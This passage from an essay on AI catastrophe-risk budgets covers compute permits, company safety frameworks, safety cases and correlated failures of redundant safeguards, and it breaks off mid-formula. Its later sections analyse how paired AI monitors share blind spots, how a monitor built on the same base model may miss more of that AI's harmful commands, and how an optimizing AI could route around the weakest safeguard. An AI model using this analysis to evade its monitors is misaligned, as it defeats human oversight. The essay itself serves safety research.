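Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for computing power, which is easier to count. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits for it. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards might need two permits per unit of computing power while a safer one needs one. Christoph does not specify the size of the cap or the multipliers, and concedes that computing power is not the same as harm. If better algorithms doubled what a model could do with the same computing power, the cap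 would allow more danger unless the regulator lowered it.

Europe's carbon market suggests that a regulator's first cap may well be wrong. It began in 2005 with too many permits, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. An AI regulator might not get the chance to correct its first cap.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would also issue tradable allowances for computing power, with the aim of improving efficiency. The allowances would cover only serving consumers, because its authors thought a cap on all development was too harsh. This would be a serious gap in a catastrophe budget, since training and the tests that companies run on unreleased models would not be covered.

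New developers need a way to get a share of the budget. If the five existing developers hold all of it, a sixth has to buy a share from a competitor, who may prefer to keep it out. The regulator could hold back 1 in 10,000 for new entrants, which would reduce every existing share by a tenth, or auction short-lived shares each year so that nobody could hoard them. Giving every new company a fixed share on top of the existing budget would be worse, because the total would grow with each arrival and a large developer could collect extra shares by splitting into several companies.

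### Proposals for sharing AI risk

Several proposals would coordinate limits across developers or countries, but none divides a total catastrophe probability into numerical shares for unequal developers or for states. The cap of 1% a month per company comes closest, but it is the same for every company and would not fall if a fourth company joined the three in the calculation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats risk tolerance as a budget that can be divided among capabilities, such as coding, but only within one developer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common thresholds to prevent a race to the bottom between companies. Ten companies that each met such a threshold would together still carry about ten times the risk of one.

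Governments have set numerical shares of AI chips. A US rule from January 2025 capped imports by each country in its middle tier at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027 (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). A country could double its cap by adopting American export controls. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia got the same basic cap, although Saudi Arabia has about four times as many people. The US government withdrew the rule in May 2025.

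AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Participating countries cap their production of robots and computing power, and companies buy permits at auction and can trade them, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). In the scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s.

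*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, expects the robot caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, because countries would repeat their dispute over carbon. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides which training practices to ban in the scenario. The plan also does not divide the danger itself. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's authors puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries follow it. That is 150 times the example budget.

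Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold capital buffers, and added "macro-prudential" rules for dangers that build up across many banks at once. Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, applies both ideas to the systems that AI companies use internally. The main measure multiplies three numbers:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

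Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry, so a model with half the maximum autonomy and a fifth of the maximum reach would score a tenth of its training compute. Two other measures cover how much expert testing the model has had and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. An hour of testing counts for less if the testers lack independence or have limited access to the model.

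A high compute-at-risk or inconsistent behavior requires a larger buffer, which means more testing, more independent audits or slower deployment. The largest companies face stricter rules, and everyone's buffers grow when capabilities advance quickly across the industry. A government coordinator also watches for links between companies, such as shared training data or a single attack that works on two companies' models. Mehta suggests lighter requirements for small developers and grants for academic and non-profit ones, to avoid shutting out newcomers.

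These buffers respond to the industry's total risk but do not limit it. Since autonomy and reach are measured relative to the current maximum, every company could double its model's autonomy without changing anyone's score. Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in places, because auditors have no balance sheet for capabilities and no central bank could rescue the system after a failure.

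*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for risk instead of rationing it. Developers would pay the government a mandatory fee based on their estimated risk of catastrophe, and the money would help fund safety research. The estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. A fee avoids arguments over how to divide the budget, and newcomers pay on the same terms as everyone else. But the regulator would set only the price of risk, and developers would choose how much to take. If the fee were too low, they could all pay it and still exceed the total budget.

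## The case against dividing a catastrophe probability at all

Budgets, permits and fees all depend on an estimate of each developer's risk. Some safety engineers and AI researchers distrust those estimates, and others object to how people use them. Only some of their objections are to having a total, and the rest are to dividing it.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every part works as designed. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the lander's legs probably jolted as they unfolded, high above the surface, and that the leg sensors sent a brief signal. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 meters up. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, but nobody had accounted for how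 they would interact.

The same could happen in the example deployment if the AI balances an electricity grid. Suppose the AI moves power from one line to another, which would normally overload the second line for a few seconds. The monitor detects the overload, and the shutdown system stops the AI halfway through the transfer. Because the transfer is unfinished, the overload lasts long enough to disconnect the line and black out the country. The AI did not issue a harmful command, the monitor did not miss one and the shutdown did not fail, so the fault tree for this deployment does not include the blackout.

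Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to prevent and maps who or what controls each process, including managers and regulators. For each control action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. On the grid, they would ask what happens if the order to stop the AI arrives during a transfer. The analysis produces a constraint, such as "never stop the AI during a transfer unless a backup takes over", rather than a probability. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the methods that developers can adapt to AI.

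This is a strong objection to dividing the budget among components. A company could keep the model, the monitor and the staff within their shares and still exceed its total, because none of the shares covers interactions. It could reserve a share for interactions, but it couldn't calculate that share from the failure rates of the parts. The objection is much weaker against dividing the budget among failure conditions, as aviation does, because a national blackout counts against the same share whether or not any component broke. The total can also still serve as a goal, though the objection is a good reason to distrust any estimate of it built up from parts.

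### A guess divided into smaller guesses

Another objection is that any probability of AI catastrophe is a guess, and that dividing it makes it look like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, partly because the technology changes quickly.

Suppose experts put the example system's total risk somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A company that assigns 4 in 10,000 to the model and 3 in 10,000 to the monitor is distinguishing between risks that differ by 1 in 10,000, although its estimate of the total could be wrong by nearly 100 in 10,000. A reader who sees "2.9 in 10,000" in a safety document may assume that somebody calculated the risk, when the company only divided up a total.

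Dividing a question into parts can improve an estimate, because narrow questions are often easier to judge and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the errors won't cancel if they have a common source. If analysts wrongly believe a model is honest, they may underestimate the chance of failure for all three of the model, the monitor and the staff.

If nobody can tell whether a system's risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, nobody can tell whether it meets a total budget of 1 in 1,000. Dividing the budget doesn't fix this, and mainly makes the guess about the risk more persuasive.

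### A limit that becomes an allowance

A budget may also discourage companies from reducing risk further than it requires. A company that is allowed a risk of 1 in 1,000 has little reason to spend money on reaching 1 in 10,000. Redmill made the same complaint about safety integrity levels.

An undivided total has this problem too, but some methods of division make it worse. Iterative risk allocation between years and trading between developers both get more value from the same total by ensuring that all of it gets used. Non-transferable shares, like those for aircraft failure conditions, leave some of the budget unused.

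A regulator can reduce the problem by also requiring companies to keep cutting risk wherever that is reasonably practicable, as British law does. The budget is then a maximum, and meeting it doesn't end a company's obligations.

### What the critics would use instead

One alternative is to require several independent barriers, much as aviation rules forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes such layers as "defense in depth". During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which restrict what they can reach. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, it adds protections against misuse.

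A company can also tie required safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, and nobody had to estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack. The overhead of one safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring, is about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A capability threshold doesn't show whether that is too much or too little.

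Governments could instead limit what goes into AI development. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests several stopgap rules for the United States. Companies could be barred from using a model for AI research until it is six months old, or from using any model made after January 2026 for that research. The government might also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Inspectors could use records to check whether companies follow such limits, but they cannot check a probability that way. Regulators would still need some idea of how dangerous the research is to choose a six-month delay over a three-month one.

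### What the leading companies do

The published frameworks of the leading AI companies already rely on these alternatives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists capability thresholds and the protections each one calls for. One threshold is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A developer whose AI has wide access to sensitive systems should make "a strong argument" that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy does not define "strong" in terms of probability.

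Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It does promise regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk and consider whether the benefits justify it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes these reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

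Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often related harms have happened before. It also counts the risk added by its own release as probably low if similar models are already public with few safeguards. The fear that a limit will be used as permission therefore applies to rules without numbers too, since every company could justify its release by pointing to the others. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

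OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, and in August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It counts an incident as severe if, for example, a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it decides whether to accept the risk by comparing the model with descriptions of capability and making a "holistic judgment". When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model had.

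None of the three companies bases these decisions on a maximum total probability of catastrophe, so they have no total to divide. The figures in their frameworks describe capability or the size of a harm.

### OpenAI's safety cases and Westover's objection

OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before it trains a model, well before any release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), it says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings complex new behavior.

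OpenAI's training guidelines include several checks, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

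The automatic pause works regardless of what anyone believes about the probability of catastrophe, but the vetoes depend on how much risk each reviewer thinks is too much, so two reviewers who interpret the same evidence the same way could still vote differently.

Westover expects this reliance on judgment to make safety cases fail. In the system Westover criticizes, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies will therefore offer "unprincipled judgements" that are confusing and controversial, and pressure to continue will usually prevail. The companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with a "stamp of approval". Auditors could also favor one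 company over another, since favoritism would be hard to prove without a clear standard.

Westover adds an argument that would hold even if auditors had a magic box that always predicted whether releasing a model would directly cause harm. A company that followed its predictions could still lose its algorithms to thieves, who could use them to build a dangerous model. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, and a sudden stop might leave governments too little time to reach an international agreement.

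The argument about judgment also counts against a catastrophe budget, since much the same people would supply the numbers. The magic box shows that a budget for one deployment is too narrow. A budget for everything a company does would include theft, but it would be even harder to estimate. Neither argument is specifically about division, and Westover does not reject risk assessment. Westover would prefer that governments use it as one guide to how fast AI should progress, while researchers develop a better science of it.

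### The risk in an unstated number

The main reply to these critics is that a company which refuses to state a number still accepts some risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, that the company's tests miss the capability 1 time in 20, and that releasing such a model without safeguards carries a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe. The risk from this route alone is

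0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001,

which is the whole example budget. The company would have accepted it by adopting a capability threshold, without anybody mentioning a probability.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or planned to quantify it. Their essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. They argue that sound engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that developers should update it as they learn more. When knowledge is poor, the estimate should be a wide range. Giving a range addresses much of the worry about false precision, but a regulator still has to decide what to do when the range includes values above and below the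 limit.

Collman and colleagues also ask Anthropic to publish an estimate for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, and to defend the total. This is close to a division, but it divides an estimate instead of a limit, so it gives nobody an allowance to use up. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy left out the danger of highly persuasive AI because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could have justified the omission by showing that the risk was below some percentage, but not by saying that it was poorly understood. They predict that honest totals would look reckless and discourage investors, and they think this is why companies do not publish them. If they are right, publishing a total could do more to restrain a company than to give it permission to take risks.

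### Combining numbers with fixed rules

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the events they consider unacceptable. Regulators therefore don't have to choose between the two, though critics and defenders of numbers often argue as if they did. Fixed requirements, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, guard against errors in the probabilities. A probability limit rules out barriers that meet a fixed requirement but fail too often. For example, two independent barriers that each fail half the time meet a requirement for two barriers, yet they let through a quarter of all dangerous commands.

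The fixed requirements are also harder to meet for AI. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers do not design a model's internal logic, so they cannot give the firm guarantees engineers give for a valve or a reactor. They want more research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. For now, a company can set firm rules for what surrounds the model, such as its internet access or the automatic pause in training, but it has to judge how the model itself will behave. Relying on the critics' barriers therefore requires some of the same judgment as relying on the numbers they would replace.

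### What rough shares can show

Even very uncertain shares can show which part of a safety argument is weakest, for example if experts gave only broad ranges for three terms of the grid company's safety guarantee.

| Term | Lowest plausible risk | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the specification | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Deployment shift | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Faulty proof checker | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

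The company could not use these ranges to show that it meets a budget of 1 in 1,000, because the specification alone might use up all of it or twenty times as much. But the specification's range is entirely above the others, so it is the biggest problem wherever the true values lie within the ranges. A second proof checker would be nearly a waste of money, while a narrower task with a simpler specification might reduce the risk a great deal.

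If the ranges for the specification and for deployment shift had overlapped, the experts could not have said which was worse. The table would also omit accidents like the interrupted power transfer unless someone had added a row for them, so the company would still need an analysis like Leveson's to find out which rows to include.

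## Whether failures are independent enough to multiply

Numerical shares and independent barriers both depend on how often safeguards fail together. A company can ignore joint failures when it adds shares, but not when it claims credit for redundancy, because it is then multiplying failure probabilities.

If the company doesn't know how the failures are related, the only limit it can put on the chance that all the safeguards fail is the failure rate of the most reliable one. Suppose three safeguards miss 1 in 10, 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 dangerous commands. If the misses are independent, 1 command in 50,000 gets past all three. Without that assumption, the figure could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. For this reason, ISO 26262 requires car engineers to rule out shared causes of failure before they split a requirement between two designs.

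### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate components from one shared cause. The simplest way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

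P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose each of two channels fails 1 time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in a million. If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, both fail together about 1 time in 10,000, which is about a hundred times as often. Even if only 1% are shared, both fail together about eleven times as often as they would if the failures were independent.

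The first term also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving β nearly halves the risk. If β stays at 10%, a third identical channel barely helps, because the shared causes disable it too, and making every channel ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, instead of the hundred times it would be if failures were independent.

Engineers estimate β from records where they can. The NRC keeps a database of common-cause events at American reactors, and analysts use it to estimate what fraction of pump or valve failures affected more than one unit. Where records are thin, designers score the system on a checklist, partly by judgment. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives credit for physical separation, different technologies and careful maintenance, and produces β values between about 0.5% and 10%.

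Records also miss causes that have not yet occurred. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of the 13 generators working. Two others stayed dry but were useless because water had ruined the switchgear connecting them to the plant. Three reactor cores melted. The surviving generator kept two other reactors safe because it was air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps that the flood had destroyed.

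A β based on ordinary generator faults would not have accounted for this wave. Analysts have to add such a flood to the fault tree as a separate event and count its full probability, however many generators it disables.

### Looking for shared causes in aircraft

Aircraft engineers search for shared causes before they multiply failure probabilities. In a common mode analysis, they take each AND gate in the fault tree and go through a checklist of things its branches might share, such as a misunderstood requirement, a software library, a faulty batch of parts, a power supply or a mechanic who services both. For each item, they have to show that it cannot disable both branches, or else change the design.

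Two related analyses cover physical causes. In one, engineers inspect each zone of the aircraft for parts that could damage others nearby, such as a pipe that could leak onto a computer. In the other, they consider outside events such as fire and bird strikes. The FAA handles some shared causes entirely outside the numerical limit. For example, fragments from a burst engine rotor can cut through several systems at once, so manufacturers have to meet separate design rules for rotor bursts.

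A common mode analysis usually produces a list of causes that the engineers have dealt with, not a value for β.

### Programs written by separate teams

Physical separation does not help when two designers make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several teams therefore write the same program without consulting one another, and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later developed STPA.)

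Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once each version had passed the required 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared their answers with those of a trusted program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight versions failed together.

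About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped debug. One explanation they offer is that compilers and tests catch ordinary slips and leave the subtle faults that many people make. If so, testing each version more thoroughly would reduce its failures but raise the fraction it shares with the others.

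The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Redundancy can still be useful despite the result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single ones, although some groups were worse than some single versions. In another experiment they describe, a second version caught about 70% of the first one's failures. The roughly 30% it missed is well above the usual range of β for hardware.

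### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee explained the pattern in 1985. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Define the difficulty of an input as the chance that a randomly chosen program, out of all those that people might write, fails on it. Two teams that work in complete isolation then fail independently on any given input, but over all inputs

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

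Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 6% of harmful commands are well disguised, and that any monitor the company might build would miss half of those and none of the others. Each monitor then misses 3 in 100 harmful commands, as in the example deployment. Two monitors would both miss a quarter of the disguised commands, or 1.5 in 100 of all harmful commands. Multiplying 3 in 100 by itself gives 0.09 in 100, which is about 17 times too low. A miss by the first monitor is evidence that the command was disguised, which makes the second monitor more likely to miss it too.

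Littlewood and colleagues conclude that two versions that each fail 1 time in 1,000 can't be assumed to fail together only 1 time in a million, so the pair's failure rate has to be measured.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave a more hopeful answer. If the teams have to use different methods, different inputs will be hard for each. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods:

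P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance.

The covariance can be negative, so in theory a pair of monitors can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose one monitor reads the text of a command and misses half of the well-disguised ones, which make up 6% of the total. A second simulates what the command would do to the electricity grid and misses half of those issued in unusual weather, which are a different 6%. Each monitor still misses 3 in 100, but no command gets past both.

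The covariance between failures is hard to know in advance. Airbus used different methods for the flight control software of its A320, but regulators did not rely on this when they certified the aircraft. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defense against mistakes in the requirements.

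### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made it easy to produce separate versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then passed a million tests without a failure. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same test 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

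Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of the gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

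*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 12 models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, the share was 24%. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. This is a concern for safeguards, because a second one matters most in rare and extreme situations.

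### Models that share wrong answers

Studies of question answering also find shared errors, though not all of them measure what you need for a fault tree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice results and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

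This is good evidence that models share misconceptions, but it does not provide a value for β. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. A monitor can be wrong about a harmful command in only one way, by letting it through, so two monitors that both miss the command always count as agreeing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure that compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the rates are equal, and 1 is the maximum. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The scores rose with capability. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

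*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most useful figure for a pair of monitors, the correlation φ between two models' errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models err on exactly the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Across all pairs of models, φ averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

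Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for AI judges whose errors are equally correlated. Items on which people disagreed were harder for the models too, but this explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of independent voters, so the models seem to share difficulties that people do not have.

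### Two monitors in the example deployment

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that also misses 3 in 100 harmful commands, and either monitor can block a command alone. If each misses a fraction p, both miss

p² + φ × p × (1 − p).

For small p this is close to φ × p, so the correlation φ multiplies p just as β does. The table applies Kohli's correlations to the earlier fault tree, in which the AI has a 2 in 100 chance of issuing a harmful command and the shutdown system has a 2 in 100 chance of failing.

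| Correlation between the monitors | Both miss, per 1,000 harmful commands | Total risk over five years, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.161 (Kohli's lowest pair) | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.391 (average) | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.603 (highest pair) | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| 1 (no benefit) | 30 | 10 |

The second monitor is still worth having, because at the average correlation it lowers the total risk from 10 in 10,000 to 6.5 in 10,000. The danger is that the company assumes independence and accepts weaker monitors as a result. If two monitors were independent, each could miss 17 in 100 and the pair would miss only 3 in 100. At the average correlation, the same pair would miss 8.6 in 100, and the total risk would be 21 in 10,000, more than twice the budget. For the pair to miss only 3 in 100 at that correlation, each monitor could miss only about 7 in 100.

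Applying these correlations to monitors is an assumption, because Kohli's models were not spotting dangerous commands and were wrong about 30% of the time on the main dataset. But the number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across several datasets on which the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%, so the overlap does not obviously disappear as errors become rarer. If it persisted in monitors that each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, both monitors in a pair would miss about 1 in 2,600, instead of the 1 in a million expected if they failed independently.

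The fault tree also multiplies the chance that the AI issues a harmful command by the chance that the monitor misses it. The second figure has to be the miss rate for harmful commands that this particular AI would issue. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A monitor built on the same base model as the AI might likewise miss a larger share of the AI's harmful commands than of test commands written by people, even if neither model intends this.

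### Which differences reduce the overlap

Using different models did more to make failures independent than any other change Nogueira and colleagues tested. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Two copies of one model with different instructions should therefore get almost no credit as separate monitors.

Buying the second model from another company is not enough to make the two models' failures independent. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement remains when the developers differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which covers 15 models estimating numerical quantities, reports that errors were no more correlated within a model family than between families. The correlation was about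 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme items.

It is also unclear whether stronger models make better partners. Kim and Goel and their colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures when writing code. The studies measure different things, so both could be right. In any case, failures overlap far less in some pairs than in others, so a company could test several candidates and choose the pair with the least overlap.

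The failure rate also depends on how the company combines the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, worse than the best single model at 9.5%. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. If any one monitor can block a command, the company benefits from how rarely they all fail together, but it also has to handle every monitor's false alarms.

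Littlewood and Miller's theory favors safeguards that work in different ways. Aircraft designers already install speed instruments based on different physical principles. The company could pair an AI monitor with a conventional limiter or with people. In Kohli's study, the measure that gave 2.2 effective votes for the models gave 5.8 for human annotators, so people's errors overlapped less with one another than the models' did. That does not show how much people's errors overlap with a model's, and none of these AI studies measured the overlap between a model and a limiter.

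The company can measure the correlation between its own two monitors. Suppose each monitor misses 3 in 100 harmful commands, and the company tries 1,000 realistic ones on both. It should expect both monitors to miss about one command if their misses are independent, and about 12 if they have Kohli's average correlation. If each monitor misses only 1 in 1,000, independence would mean one joint miss in a million commands, so the company would learn almost nothing from the same 1,000 trials.

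## Whether an optimizing system will concentrate failure in the loosest share

Two monitors can share a blind spot even if nothing is searching for it. An optimizing AI system, which compares many possible actions and takes the one that scores highest on some goal, may find the blind spot and use it, even if catastrophe isn't its goal. For example, if a grid-balancing AI scores higher when power is cheaper, and power is cheapest when the AI skips a safety check that nobody enforces, the highest-scoring plan will skip the check.

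Engineers developed apportionment for parts that fail at random. A pump doesn't fail more often because it was given a larger share of the budget. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, with attackers, who can study a defense before choosing where to strike. Levy and Perl treat failures as random when they test neural networks on disturbed images. If one possible disturbance in a million makes a network misclassify an image, random noise will fool it about once in a million tries, but someone who searches for that disturbance can fool it every time.

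### Ten routes to harm

Suppose the example system could cause a catastrophe by any of ten routes. Each route is a way of doing its job that relies on one safeguard, and each safeguard has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap. In typical use, the system has a 1 in 100 chance of taking any given route during the five years. If it takes a route whose safeguard has a gap, the catastrophe happens. The average failure chance for each route is then

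0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,

and the ten routes add up to the whole budget of 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the system always picks the route that scores highest on its objective. If scores are unrelated to gaps, the chosen route has a 1 in 100 chance of having a gap, which is ten times the budget, even though the other nine routes now add nothing. But routes with gaps will often score higher, because a route on which nothing gets blocked tends to be quicker or cheaper. A system that finds and uses any gap causes a catastrophe whenever at least one exists, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰.

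| How the system behaves | Chance of catastrophe over five years |
|---|---|
| Takes each route 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Always takes the best-paying route, gap or no gap | 1 in 100 |
| Finds and uses any gap | 9.6 in 100 |

The safeguards are equally good in all three rows.

The union bound still holds here, but the company applied it to the wrong behavior. Let b be the way the system actually behaves, and qᵢ(b) the chance that it causes a catastrophe by route i when it behaves that way. Then

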